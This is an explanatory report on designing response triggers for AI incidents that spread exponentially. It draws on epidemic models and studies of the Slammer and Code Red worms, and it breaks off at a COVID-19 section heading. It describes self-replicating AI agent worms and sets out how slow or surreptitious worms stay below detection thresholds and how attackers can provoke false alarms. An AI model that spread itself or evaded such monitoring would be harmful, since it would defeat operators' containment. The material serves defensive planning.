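# Setting response triggers for AI incidents whose harms spread exponentially

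## Exponential growth and the parts of a response trigger

A response trigger is a rule, set before an incident, that specifies which measurement to watch, at what level to act, what action to take and who carries it out. Public health, finance and nuclear safety have used such rules for decades. Companies that deploy AI systems, and the regulators that oversee them, now have to design them for incidents in which each case of harm produces more cases. The harm can double within hours, and a team that waits until it is obvious to discuss its options has usually missed the time when a modest action would have been enough. The right level at which to act depends on how fast the harm grows, how long the response takes and how much of the harm is visible.

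### Harms that copy themselves and harms that are only frequent

Epidemiologists classify outbreaks by where new cases come from. The Merck Veterinary Manual's *Epidemic curve, propagated source* defines a propagated outbreak as one in which existing cases infect further cases directly, separately from the original source. In a common-source outbreak, everyone falls ill from the same source. The CDC, the US public health agency, uses the 2008–2009 salmonella outbreak from contaminated peanut butter as a teaching example. Cases rose gradually and levelled off while people continued to eat the peanut butter.

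AI harms divide in the same way. An agent worm consists of malicious instructions or software that use an AI model to spread, without human help, between machines or AI agents (programs in which an AI model takes actions such as running commands). *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that researchers released from a single machine into an isolated test network, where it installed working copies of itself on other machines. Viral misuse is harmful use of an AI service that grows because users copy it from one another. Its growth can follow the same pattern as a worm's.

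Errors that cooperating agents pass along are a borderline case of exponential growth. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent can accept another's mistaken output as valid input, whereas the same mistake in a single-agent system stays isolated. Whether the error multiplies depends on how many agents each faulty output reaches, so in a simple chain, where each output reaches only one agent, the error is passed along without multiplying.

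The arithmetic of doubling applies only to harms that copy themselves. A faulty model update that gives every user the same bad advice is a common-source harm. It may be enormous, but withdrawing the update ends it. Other harms continue because no single action ends them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call these "standing conditions" and give psychological harm from chatbots as an example. OpenAI reports that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. A trigger that fires whenever such harm is present would fire permanently. Gomez and colleagues instead propose watching for an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution, much as banks compare fraud losses with a baseline.

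### Doubling time, the reproduction number and the logistic curve

When each case produces new ones at a steady pace, the total grows in proportion to itself. Starting from N₀ cases, the total after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/D)

where D is the doubling time. The same curve can take the form N₀ × e^(rt), where r is the growth rate and D = ln(2)/r. With a doubling time of six hours, one case becomes 16 after a day, 256 after two days and 4,096 after three.

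Monitoring systems often record new cases per hour rather than the running total. The blogger jefftk (2023) derives the conversion between them in *Weekly Incidence vs Cumulative Infections*. New cases per unit of time equal the running total multiplied by ln(2)/D, where D is the doubling time. A total of 625 cases that doubles every six hours therefore implies about 72 new cases an hour.

The reproduction number is the average number of new cases that each case causes. An outbreak grows when this number is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. *AgentWorm* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents by multiplying the number of peers an agent contacts per cycle by the probability that the attack succeeds on contact. With five contacts per cycle, a success rate above 20% produces more than one new infection per cycle, which is enough to sustain an outbreak. A much lower success rate is enough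 if agents stay infected for many cycles. *AgentWorm* assumes that operators clear 5% of infected agents per cycle, so an agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average. At that clearance rate, a success rate just above 1% is enough for each infected agent to cause more than one new infection, on average, before it is cleared.

A reproduction number of 2 means that cases double every generation, as Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) point out in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, but it doesn't show how fast cases spread, because a generation may last an hour or a month. If the time g between a case and the cases it causes is always the same, the reproduction number equals 2^(g/D), where D is the doubling time. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* gives the equivalent exponential form, e^(rg), where r is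 the growth rate. The doubling time determines how early to trigger a response, and the reproduction number determines how strong the response has to be. At a reproduction number of 2, the response must prevent more than half of all transmissions before cases start to fall.

Growth slows eventually because targets run out. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 analysis of computer worms, use the standard model:

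di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

Here i is the infected share of all vulnerable machines and β is the rate at which an infected machine reaches vulnerable ones. The factor (1 − i) is the share of those contacts that land on a machine not yet infected. The solution is the S-shaped logistic curve,

i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which half the machines are infected. When 1% of the population is infected, growth is only 1% slower than exponential, and at 50% it has halved. The exponential formula is therefore a good approximation as long as the harm stays within a few percent of its possible targets. Where it errs, it overstates the growth to come, which makes a trigger fire early. Nobody should wait for the curve to bend by itself, since by then much of the vulnerable population is already affected; the Slammer worm of 2003 infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines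 within ten minutes, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*.

Chance also matters in the first hours. In 100 simulated outbreaks of one worm in *Internet Quarantine*, the worm had infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours, but 80% at the 95th percentile, because some copies happened to find targets early. Moore and colleagues conclude that a defence designed for the average outbreak will fail regularly. Planners can allow for this by assuming a doubling time somewhat shorter than their best estimate.

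### Reaction time and the reporting fraction

Reaction time runs from when a signal becomes measurable to when the action takes effect, and includes detecting, deciding and acting. Health agencies divide their delays in a similar way. Their 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to respond. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events in Thailand between January 2024 and June 2025. Officials detected 85% of them on time, notified 73% on time and responded to 83% on time, but only 50% met all three targets, which is close to the product of the three percentages. An organisation that measures only its detection speed will therefore overestimate how fast it reacts. The blogger jefftk points out in *Weekly Incidence Including Delay* (2023) that cases keep growing while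 the response gets under way, so detection cannot use up all the time allowed for delay.

Deciding is the easiest stage for planners to shorten. A pre-committed action is one that the organisation has authorised before the incident, so staff only need to confirm that the indicator has crossed its threshold.

The reporting fraction is the share of true cases that the monitoring system detects. It is rarely close to 100%, because victims may not complain and a compromised agent may leave no obvious trace. CDC's *Rt*, an explainer on the reproduction number, shows that a steady reporting fraction leaves the estimated trend unbiased, because it shrinks earlier and later counts by the same proportion. An analyst can therefore estimate the doubling time without knowing the reporting fraction, but needs it to estimate the true number of cases. The trend becomes unreliable when the fraction changes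 quickly, as it might if press coverage prompted users to report abuse they had previously ignored.

### The threshold formula

Suppose a deployer decides that an incident must stay below H cases in total. During the reaction time R, the number of cases multiplies by 2^(R/D). The number of true cases at the start of that period can therefore be at most H / 2^(R/D). Monitoring sees only the fraction p of them, so the trigger must fire by

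p × H / 2^(R/D) observed cases.

R should include the lag between a case and its appearance in the data. A team that measures R only from the alarm omits this lag and sets the threshold too high. The formula also assumes that growth stays exponential with the same doubling time throughout R, and that the action then stops growth immediately.

Take a limit of 10,000 cases, a doubling time of six hours and a reporting fraction of 5%.

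| Reaction time | Doublings before the action works | True cases when the trigger must fire | Observed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1 | 5,000 | 250 |
| 24 hours | 4 | 625 | about 31 |
| 48 hours | 8 | about 39 | about 2 |
| 72 hours | 12 | about 2 | about 0.1 |

An organisation that can react within a day has a workable threshold of about 31 reports. One that needs three days would have to act at about two true cases, and the chance that monitoring has detected even one of those is roughly one in ten. Its trigger therefore has to be an earlier sign than a case count, such as a single confirmed sample of code that copies itself. International health rules provide a precedent. Gomez and colleagues note that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

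Counting fails when the reaction time is longer than D × log₂(pH/m), where m is the smallest number of reports that stands out from ordinary noise. With m = 10, this limit is about 34 hours in the example.

Halving the limit H brings forward the time at which it is reached by one doubling time, here six hours, so a rough figure for tolerable harm is good enough. An error in the doubling time matters far more because it is in the exponent. If the true doubling time is four hours rather than six, and the trigger fires at 625 true cases with a 24-hour reaction time, the total reaches 40,000.

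Ignoring the reporting fraction is even worse, because a team that waits for 625 observed cases acts when there are 12,500 true ones and ends with 200,000. In *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025) show that under-reporting in an epidemic delays the crossing of any case threshold by ln(1/p)/r, where p is the reporting fraction and r is the growth rate. The reporting lag adds to this delay. In the example, under-reporting alone delays the response by 26 hours.

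Epidemic modellers have worked backwards from a limit in much the same way. *Lockdown as a last resort option in case of COVID-19 epidemic rebound* starts from the number of intensive-care beds that policymakers in France are willing to fill. To keep the peak at 62 beds per million people, lockdown has to begin when intensive-care admissions reach 3.0 to 3.7 per million. If the limit is 154 beds per million, lockdown has to begin at 7.8 to 9.5 admissions per million. The trigger rises almost in proportion to the limit, as the simple formula predicts, although the paper's model is much more detailed.

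### Stopping growth and slowing it

Containment cuts transmission from affected to unaffected systems or people without curing those already affected. It stops growth only if it brings the reproduction number below 1. A weaker measure lengthens the doubling time but leaves the growth exponential. For example, Moore and colleagues note that throttling every computer, so that it opens connections to new machines more slowly, could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten without changing the pattern of its growth.

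Slowing the spread still helps if it happens early. If the organisation that needs 72 hours to stop the harm can throttle the service within six hours, and so stretch the doubling time from six hours to 60, cases double once before the throttle works and about 1.1 times in the remaining 66 hours. Over the full 72 hours they multiply by 4.3 instead of 4,096. The trigger can therefore be set at about 2,300 true cases, or 117 observed ones, provided the organisation still stops the harm by hour 72.

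The effect of a response can depend as much on what it blocks as on how quickly it arrives. *Internet Quarantine* compares two defences in simulations of a worm modelled on Code-Red, which spread in 2001. Blacklisting blocks the addresses of machines known to be infected, so every new infection requires a new entry. Content filtering blocks traffic that contains the worm's code, so one signature covers all later copies. To keep infections to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours, blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes, while filtering could take up to two hours. This advantage depends on the copies looking alike. In the extreme case, where a worm changes its code with every infection, filtering would need a new signature each time and would work no better than blacklisting. AI-driven worms that adapt their attack to each target may come closer to that case.

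Those simulations assumed that every machine took part. Another put filters only at the 100 largest internet providers, which covered 99.7% of the paths between networks with vulnerable machines. A worm ten times as aggressive still infected at least 18% of its targets, however fast the reaction. For an AI service, an unmonitored interface or a copy of the model outside the provider's control could leave a similar gap.

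New cases still occur after a successful stop. If containment lowers the reproduction number to 0.5, each active case leads on average to one more before the chain ends; at 0.9, it leads to nine more. A planner should set H below the real limit to leave room for these additional cases.

### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has five parts: an indicator, a threshold, an action, an authority and a rule for standing down. The Institute of Medicine's *Indicators and Triggers* (2013), a planning guide for health disasters in the United States, recommends choosing the actions first and then looking for indicators that would justify them. This order keeps planners from collecting measurements that lead to no decision.

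OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid, sets out a cholera plan for the Democratic Republic of the Congo in *Acting Ahead of Epidemics* (2026). The plan shows how the parts of a response trigger fit together. Each week, staff check three indicators in each health zone: suspected cases, deaths and cases per head of population. They grade each indicator by its weekly rate of increase and by comparison with past data. The trigger fires when at least one indicator stays at level 3 for three consecutive weeks and a laboratory or clinic has confirmed one case. Each activation releases $750,000 for activities that the partners have already agreed, and the plan allows up to four activations in two years. AI deployers can borrow the plan's structure but not its numbers. The three-week wait filters out noise, but a harm that doubles every six hours would double 84 times in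 that period.

For an AI incident, the indicator usually has to combine many small events. Gomez and colleagues find that existing AI rules assess incidents one at a time and so miss harms that become serious only in aggregate. They propose grouping incidents that share a root cause within a set period and applying the threshold to the group. A lower threshold gains time but causes more false alarms, which are alarms raised when no incident is growing.

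The Institute of Medicine distinguishes "scripted" triggers, which frontline staff can act on immediately, from "non-scripted" ones, which require expert analysis. A scripted response is fast but may be too large or too small. For a harm that doubles in hours, it makes sense to script the first containment step and leave heavier measures to judgement. OCHA asks for "no regrets" actions, which do no harm and still bring some benefit if the alarm proves false. Where analysis is necessary, the plan should name who receives the alert, who assesses it and who decides. If one of these names is missing at night or on a holiday, the response can be delayed by more doublings than a poor detector would cause.

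The stand-down rule says when the measures may be lifted and by whom. Case counts are a better guide to this decision than to the decision to start the measures. Parag, Lambert and colleagues show that when cases are falling, under-reporting makes the observed count drop below a given level too early and the reporting lag makes it drop too late, so the two errors partly cancel, whereas during growth they add up. However, a low count shows only that containment is working. If the vulnerability behind the incident is still open and a few active cases remain, lifting the measures restarts growth at the old doubling time, so the rule should also require proof that the vulnerability has been repaired.

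## The Slammer worm of 2003 and the search for automatic detection

Computer scientists had been studying how to contain internet worms since Code Red infected about 360,000 web servers in July 2001. The Slammer worm of January 2003, also called Sapphire, spread too quickly for any response involving a human decision to limit the number of infections. It was still unclear which automatic triggers could contain such a worm, and much of the research on that question applies to any harm that copies itself.

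### The first ten minutes

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software that a researcher had discovered in July 2002. Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public, but tens of thousands of machines still lacked it.

During the worm's first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). At that pace, one infected machine becomes about 130 after one minute and about 18,000 after two. After roughly three minutes the worm reached its full scanning rate, sending more than 55 million messages per second to internet addresses in search of vulnerable machines. Growth then slowed because many networks had no capacity left for its traffic. Within ten minutes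 of its release, the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines. Monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, 43% of them in the United States, and the true total was higher.

The worm carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone caused flight cancellations and cash machine failures. Moore and colleagues add that it disabled data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Most of this damage was local. An infected machine sent packets as fast as it could, which filled its own site's connection or crashed the site's network equipment.

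The researchers monitored blocks of mostly unused addresses, about one address in 16,000 across the internet, where almost any incoming traffic is suspicious. Errors in the worm's random-number generator meant that many copies never probed these blocks, so the researchers inferred its growth in those first minutes from the total rate of probes instead of counting infections directly. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) had already explained why the probe rate is the better indicator. The rate of probes arriving at a site is proportional to the number of machines infected at that moment, while the count of distinct infected addresses lags because each new copy takes time to probe any particular site.

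### Why Slammer outran Code Red

Slammer and Code Red both picked addresses at random and attacked whatever they found there. The early growth rate of such a worm is the number of probes each copy sends per second multiplied by the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Slammer had fewer possible targets than Code Red, so it spread faster only because each copy sent more probes per second.

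Code Red had to open a connection to each address before it could attack. It ran 99 threads (parallel strands of a program), each of which generated an address and waited for a reply or a time-out before trying another. Slammer needed no reply. The entire worm was 376 bytes and fitted into a single packet, so every probe was also a complete attack. Only the capacity of the infected machine's internet connection limited how fast it could send probes. Moore and colleagues estimate that each copy sent an average of 4,000 probes per second, and they observed one sending 26,000.

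With 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, a copy of the worm that sends 4,000 probes per second finds a new victim about every 14 seconds. This gives a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured value. A planner can make the same estimate before an outbreak from the rate at which a compromised system contacts others and the share of those contacts likely to succeed.

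Code Red's doubling time is less certain than Slammer's, even though its outbreak lasted most of a day. Moore and colleagues estimated it at 37 minutes. Staniford and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the probes that one site received and found that each infected server initially compromised about 1.8 others per hour, which implies a doubling time of about 23 minutes. Over four hours, infections would grow 90-fold at the slower rate and about 1,300-fold at the faster one. A team that sets its threshold during an outbreak will have less data than these researchers did, so it has reason to plan with the shorter doubling time.

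Code Red stopped spreading at the end of its first day, as it was programmed to, and became active again on 1 August. This time each infected server spread it to only about 0.7 others per hour. Staniford and colleagues conclude that owners had repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in the eleven days between. The repairs lengthened the doubling time from 23 minutes to about an hour, but the worm still spread exponentially.

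### A filter that came too late

Network operators responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites had begun to block all traffic to port 1434, the numbered channel through which Slammer entered. The filters relieved congestion but protected almost no machines from infection, because even the first were applied long after the worm had infected nearly every machine it could. An hour was more than 420 times Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds. The same response would have been fast early in the Code Red outbreak, when an hour was less than twice the doubling time of 37 minutes.

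The filter was also unusually easy to apply, and almost everything it discarded was worm traffic. Few critical services used port 1434, every copy of the worm looked the same, and existing equipment could block it. Moore and colleagues point out that the choice would have been much harder for a worm on port 80, which carries web traffic, or port 53, which carries the look-ups that turn site names into addresses, because blocking either port could have done more damage than the worm. Code Red did use port 80. Some sites blocked the port anyway, and others used equipment that searched web traffic for the worm's text and discarded only the matching requests.

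This difference affects how low a threshold can be. If a false alarm does almost no harm, the trigger can fire on weak evidence, and the organisation can respond several doublings earlier. An AI provider could list in advance the functions it can switch off with little harm to legitimate users, such as a rarely used connector, and give them lower thresholds than the main service.

Slammer was also easy to find, because infected machines kept probing until someone stopped them. Had the worm stopped probing after ten minutes, Moore and colleagues estimate that identifying the attack would have taken hours or days, and more than 75,000 compromised machines could have remained available for later use. Even with visible evidence, analysis was slow compared with the outbreak. Weaver (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, announced the team's preliminary findings on 31 January,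 six days after the worm's release.

Faster worms were already conceivable. Staniford and colleagues had noted in August 2002 that a randomly scanning worm spends most of its time infecting its first 10,000 machines. This takes about 13 doublings, or eight hours at Code Red's slower estimated pace, and a trigger would normally have to fire during those hours. An attacker can skip this phase by preparing a "hit list" of 10,000 to 50,000 probably vulnerable addresses. Each time the worm infects a machine, it gives the new copy half of its remaining list, so the copies work through the whole list in seconds. A flash worm extends the method to a list of nearly every vulnerable machine on the internet. Staniford and colleagues estimate that it could infect them all in tens of seconds, and later lecture slides by the computer scientist Stefan Savage mention a debate over whether half a second might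 be enough. A trigger that waits for evidence of growth is useless against a flash worm, and only limits already in force when the attack begins can reduce the damage.

### How quickly containment must act

*Internet Quarantine* asked how fast and how widespread any containment system would have to be, whatever technology it used. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine sending ten probes per second. They assumed at first that every machine on the internet took part in the defence and learned of each infection after a fixed reaction time. They judged each defence by the number of machines infected after 24 hours, because they assumed specialists would need at least that long to develop and distribute a cure.

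To contain the worm, blacklisting had to cut off infected addresses within 20 minutes. At ten random probes per second, an infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to hit one of the 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses. If it is blacklisted sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average (a reproduction number below 1), and the outbreak dies out. When blacklisting took two hours or more, the worm reached every vulnerable machine within the day.

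With filtering, by contrast, the worm spreads freely until the filter starts and then stops everywhere at once. The two-hour limit for filtering is therefore the time that a fast outbreak needs to reach 1% of its targets, the most that the researchers allowed. Suspending abusive accounts one by one is like blacklisting, because the provider has to act on each account before it produces a successor. If the provider can block the technique that all the accounts share, it has until the total approaches its limit to act, and the threshold formula applies.

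The two-hour figure is for a fast outbreak, at the 95th percentile, because the researchers wanted to allow for a worm that finds vulnerable machines early by chance. A filter timed for the average outbreak would miss its target roughly half the time.

A worm that spreads ten times as fast leaves a tenth of the time to respond. At 100 probes per second, blacklisting had to react within three minutes to keep infections to 10%, and filtering within 18 minutes. (The paper elsewhere links the 18 minutes to a 1% limit, but scaling its two-hour result to a worm ten times as fast gives 12 minutes for 1%.) At 1,000 probes per second, filtering had to react within about two minutes. The same scaling, applied to Slammer's probe rate and number of targets, gives about 14 seconds for blacklisting and less than a minute and a half for filtering.

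Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone would deploy filters. They reconstructed the internet's structure from routing records for the day of the Code Red outbreak and placed filters that took two hours to react in different parts of it. With filters at the edge of 75% of customer networks, the worm still reached more than 25% of vulnerable machines in a day. With filters at the 20 largest internet providers, it reached only a minority, and with filters at the 40 largest, it reached less than 5%. Filters at large providers are more effective because those providers carry other networks' traffic, while a filter at a customer's edge protects only that customer. The ten largest providers could intercept nearly 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines.

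Filters in many small networks were less effective than filters at the largest providers. With filters in half of all customer networks, more than 5,000, a worm's infections could be limited to 1% only if it sent no more than two probes per second, which is slower than Code Red. Filters at the 100 largest providers could achieve the same limit at up to 30 probes per second. Above that rate, the worm could exceed the limit by spreading through the few unfiltered paths. For AI incidents, this suggests arranging containment first with the few companies that handle most of the traffic, such as model providers and the platforms that host agents.

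### Detecting the trend, not the rate

*Internet Quarantine* treats detection as part of the reaction time but does not specify how to achieve it. An alarm that sounds when suspicious traffic exceeds a fixed level is prone to false alarms, because internet traffic is noisy and a level low enough to catch a worm early also catches many harmless surges. Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, proposed "detecting the trend, not the rate". An unchecked worm keeps growing by the same percentage minute after minute, which even a large burst of stray traffic seldom does.

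Their system places monitors on unused addresses. At the end of each interval, a minute for a worm like Code Red, these monitors tell a central warning centre how many probes they received in that interval and how many distinct addresses have sent any so far. Other monitors watch traffic leaving local networks and estimate how many probes a single infected machine sends.

The count of distinct addresses needs a correction, because a newly infected machine stays invisible until one of its random probes lands on a monitor. If C is the count of addresses at the end of an interval, C′ the count one interval later, and s the chance that the monitors notice a given infected machine during an interval, then the estimated number of infected machines is

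(C′ − (1 − s) × C) / s

In the Code Red simulation, the monitors covered about a million addresses, or one in 4,096, and each infected machine sent 358 probes per minute. The chance s was about 8%, so a new infection took around 12 minutes on average to appear in the data. The correction magnifies random errors when s is small, and the corrected estimate was very noisy in another simulation with monitors on only 16,384 addresses.

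A simple threshold starts the analysis. When the number of probes exceeds twice its normal average for three intervals in a row, the warning centre switches on a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The hidden quantity here is the growth rate a, in the early-stage model

infected now = (1 + a) × infected one interval ago

The full version subtracts a term for targets that the worm has already hit. At each interval, the filter uses its current estimate of a to predict the next count, compares the prediction with the actual count, and adjusts the estimate to account for part of the difference. If the last count was 1,000 and the estimated growth is 5% per minute, the filter predicts 1,050 a minute later. If the monitors then report 1,030, the filter lowers its estimate somewhat. Its corrections get smaller as evidence accumulates.

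The alarm sounds when the estimate settles around a constant positive value, even if the estimate isn't accurate yet. If the surge has another cause, the estimate keeps fluctuating or settles around zero, and the alarm doesn't sound.

In one simulated Code Red outbreak, the filter switched on after 128 minutes. The worm reached 1% of vulnerable machines at minute 199 and 2% at minute 223, and the growth estimate stabilised between those times. Zou and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times and found that the method worked equally well in fast and slow outbreaks, partly because a faster worm produces a clearer signal. The method also detected a worm with a 1,000-address hit list before it had infected more than 2% of vulnerable machines. In a simulated Slammer outbreak, with counts taken every second, the alarm came 45 seconds after release, when about 1% of vulnerable machines were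 infected.

Waiting for confirmation gives the worm time to spread. Judging by the probe rates in the simulation, only about 0.1% of vulnerable machines were infected when the filter switched on. The worm doubled three or four times while the estimate settled. This delay was acceptable for Code Red, because the alarm still came more than two hours before half of the vulnerable machines would be infected. For Slammer, it came less than a minute before that point. Zou and colleagues accept that only an automatic response could use a warning that short.

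The researchers have weaker evidence about false alarms, even though they designed the method to avoid them. Their simulations show how early the alarm sounds during an outbreak, but not how often it would sound without one. They modeled background noise as a smooth random quantity scaled up from one network's records during the Code Red period, and assumed the same noise for Slammer because they had no data. Real surges, such as many people responding to the same news, can also grow exponentially for a while.

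Another difficulty is that somebody has to choose the counting interval before knowing how fast the next worm will spread. Counts per minute, for example, are useless against Slammer. Zou and colleagues suggest time-stamping every observation and running several estimators in parallel with different intervals. An AI provider that doesn't know whether its next incident will double in minutes or days could do the same with its abuse reports.

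### CUSUM: adding up small deviations

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, comes from quality control in factories. It keeps a running total of evidence that something has changed. Observations that look abnormal raise the total, and normal ones lower it, though never below zero. An alarm sounds when the total crosses a limit, so a series of slightly suspicious events can trigger it even if no single event would.

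Ganesh, Gunawardena and colleagues, in *Efficient quarantining of scanning worms*, apply the method to failed connections on a single computer. A worm that guesses addresses mostly reaches machines that don't answer, so its failures arrive faster than a normal user's. Let λ₀ be the normal rate of failures, λ₁ the rate expected on an infected machine, and t the time since the previous failure. After each failure, the new total is

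Q = max(0, previous Q + ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀) × t)

The part after the previous Q is the logarithm of how much more likely the observed gap is on an infected machine than on a healthy one. Suppose a healthy machine has one failure per hour and an infected one has 60. A gap of one minute adds about 3.1 to Q. A gap longer than about four minutes lowers it, and a gap of an hour resets it to zero.

The limit follows from the false alarms that the organisation will tolerate. To keep the probability of a false alarm during a period T below ε, it is enough to set the limit at

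ln(λ₀ × T / ε)

Ganesh and colleagues aim for about one false alarm per machine per year, which gives a limit of about 10.1 at one normal failure per hour. In the example, four one-minute gaps in a row would cross it. An organisation with 500 machines would still get more than one false alarm a day. Reducing that to one a year for the whole organisation raises the limit to 16.3, which six one-minute gaps would cross. Waiting for two more failures therefore cuts false alarms 500-fold, because the false-alarm rate falls exponentially as the limit rises, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. This depends on normal failures being independent of each other, however, and one faulty program can easily produce a long run of them.

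CUSUM gives the shortest expected delay for a given rate of false alarms when a known constant rate changes to another known constant rate. In an outbreak across a whole network, however, the signal keeps growing. In *When Gossip is Good*, Dash, Kveton and colleagues compared several detectors on five weeks of traffic from 37 computers at Intel, to which they added a simulated slow worm. Each computer had its own very sensitive alarm, and the detectors combined these alarms in different ways. At one false alarm per week for the whole network, a detector based on a model of exponential growth caught the worm when it had infected about 4% of the computers, while a version of CUSUM needed more than 20%. Counting alarms detected the worm only after every computer was infected, even at 100 false alarms a week.

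The result supports looking for a trend, but the test was small. Among 37 computers, 4% is one or two machines and 20% is seven or eight. Dash and colleagues also simulated 500 computers by reusing the same records, but only with a simpler model that assumed a sudden change. That model did better with 500 computers than with 37.

### Limits that are always on

Throttling avoids much of the detection problem by restricting every machine all the time. Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* describes the difference in behaviour that throttling uses. An infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections and often returns to machines it contacted recently.

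Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built such a limit into the operating system. The throttle keeps a list of the five most recent destinations and allows connections to them immediately. A connection to any other machine joins a queue, and the throttle releases one destination from the queue each second. If 100 requests are waiting, the throttle blocks all further connections. The queue is therefore a trigger, with its length as the indicator, 100 as the threshold and blocking as the pre-committed action.

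A worm that attempts v new connections per second fills the queue in about 100/(v − 1) seconds. In tests, the throttle stopped a worm making 20 attempts per second after 5.4 seconds, during which five connections got through. It stopped the 2001 worm Nimda in a quarter of a second, and a version for Slammer's type of traffic stopped Slammer in 0.02 seconds. The throttle worked without a human decision, and its mistakes usually caused legitimate users a short delay.

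However, a throttle protects other machines from an infected one and doesn't protect the machine it runs on. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a network of 16 computers, and it infected them all in just over 20 minutes. It took slightly less time when a quarter or half of them had throttles. With throttles on three quarters of the machines, it infected about half of the network in the same time, and with throttles on all of them it didn't spread at all. Yet throttles on half of the machines were enough to cut the worm's traffic by more than half. As with the port 1434 filters, a response team that watched only traffic would have believed that containment was working while infections continued at full speed.

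Slowing a worm doesn't end its exponential growth, and a calculation by Ganesh and colleagues shows why. For a scanning worm, the reproduction number is

q × v × τ

where q is the share of scanned addresses that are vulnerable, v is the number of scans per second and τ is the average time before the machine is cut off. A throttle reduces v. If nothing ever cuts the machine off, τ has no limit, so the product eventually exceeds 1 however small v is. Williamson, in *IM security virus throttling in scale free networks*, agrees that a throttle cannot stop a virus and presents it as a way to hold one back until slower and more definite measures arrive.

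The same formula shows how strict a cut-off must be. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, describe network hardware that can stop a scanning machine after fewer than ten scans. If ten scans get through, the reproduction number is ten times q, which is below 1 only if fewer than one address in ten is vulnerable. That is easily true across the internet, but it may not be inside a company whose computers all run the same software, or on a platform where every agent uses the same model.

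### Slow worms and provoked alarms

An attacker who knows a limit can stay below it. A worm that tries one new address per second never fills the throttle's queue. If it had as many targets as Code Red, each infected machine would find a new victim about every 3.3 hours, and the number of infected machines would double every 2.3 hours. Staniford and colleagues also describe "surreptitious" worms that spread without scanning, using only connections that users make anyway. Such a worm would be much harder to detect, and they argue that it could take over more than ten million machines.

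Ganesh and colleagues tested slow scanning in a simulated network where every computer ran CUSUM and a quarter of all scans found a victim. A worm that scanned ten times per second never infected a second machine. At one scan per second, the defence stopped the outbreak within half an hour in 85% of runs. At one scan every 100 seconds, it did so in only 40%, and in the other runs the worm had infected 34 machines on average. The slowest worm did better because the detector was set to treat failed scans less than about two minutes apart as suspicious, and this worm's failed scans were 133 seconds apart on average.

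Lowering the limit on each machine can catch slower worms, but it also causes more false alarms. In the Intel data, an alarm at 200 new connections in 50 seconds would have caught Slammer and four other well-known worms, with about two false alarms in five weeks. An alarm at four new connections could also have caught much slower worms, but with thousands of false alarms. Both groups therefore combined evidence from many machines. In the scheme of Ganesh and colleagues, signs of infection anywhere in the network lower the limit on every machine. For example, if the estimated share of infected machines rises from 0.1% to 1%, a limit of 10.1 falls to 7.8. With this coordination, the slow worm still spread further than the fast ones, but after half an hour no infected machine remained connected in any run.

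A slow worm also gives defenders more time. Ganesh and colleagues calculate that where fewer than 4% of scanned addresses are vulnerable, a worm that scans at a constant rate and avoids their detector takes about a day or longer to grow tenfold, which leaves people time to develop and distribute a repair. Where 25% are vulnerable, the minimum is only about six minutes, so the network still needs an automatic response.

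Attackers can also set off an automatic response on purpose. An attacker who forges an innocent machine's address on worm-like traffic may get that machine blacklisted and cut off. Trend detection is harder to fool with a single burst, but it assumes that only worms produce exponentially growing scans, and an attacker who controls enough machines could make fake scans grow exponentially too. Zou and colleagues suggest additional rules, such as checking whether the traffic converges on a few targets, which would indicate an attempt to overload them. They also propose running separate estimates on the number of probes and the number of infected addresses, though a determined attacker could fake both counts.

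The damage an attacker can do by setting off a false alarm therefore depends mainly on the response it triggers. An attacker has little reason to trigger a throttle that delays new connections by a few seconds. Triggering an automatic block on port 1434 would have achieved little more, because so little depended on that port. The same rule on port 80 would let anyone who could imitate an outbreak shut down web traffic, so a response that disruptive should require confirmation from evidence that outsiders can't easily fake, such as a captured copy of the worm.

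## Staged alerts in the COVID-19 pandemic

Slammer left network operators seconds to respond, but COVID-19 gave health authorities days or weeks, so people could still make the decisions. Many governments announced alert levels in advance and tied each to a measurement and a set of restrictions. Yang, Sürer and colleagues report in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (2021) that few governments explained how they had chosen their thresholds. Austin, Texas, is an exception. In spring 2020, the epidemiologist Lauren Ancel Meyers and her colleagues derived the city's thresholds from its hospital capacity, and Austin used staged alerts until March 2022.

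### Counting admissions instead of cases

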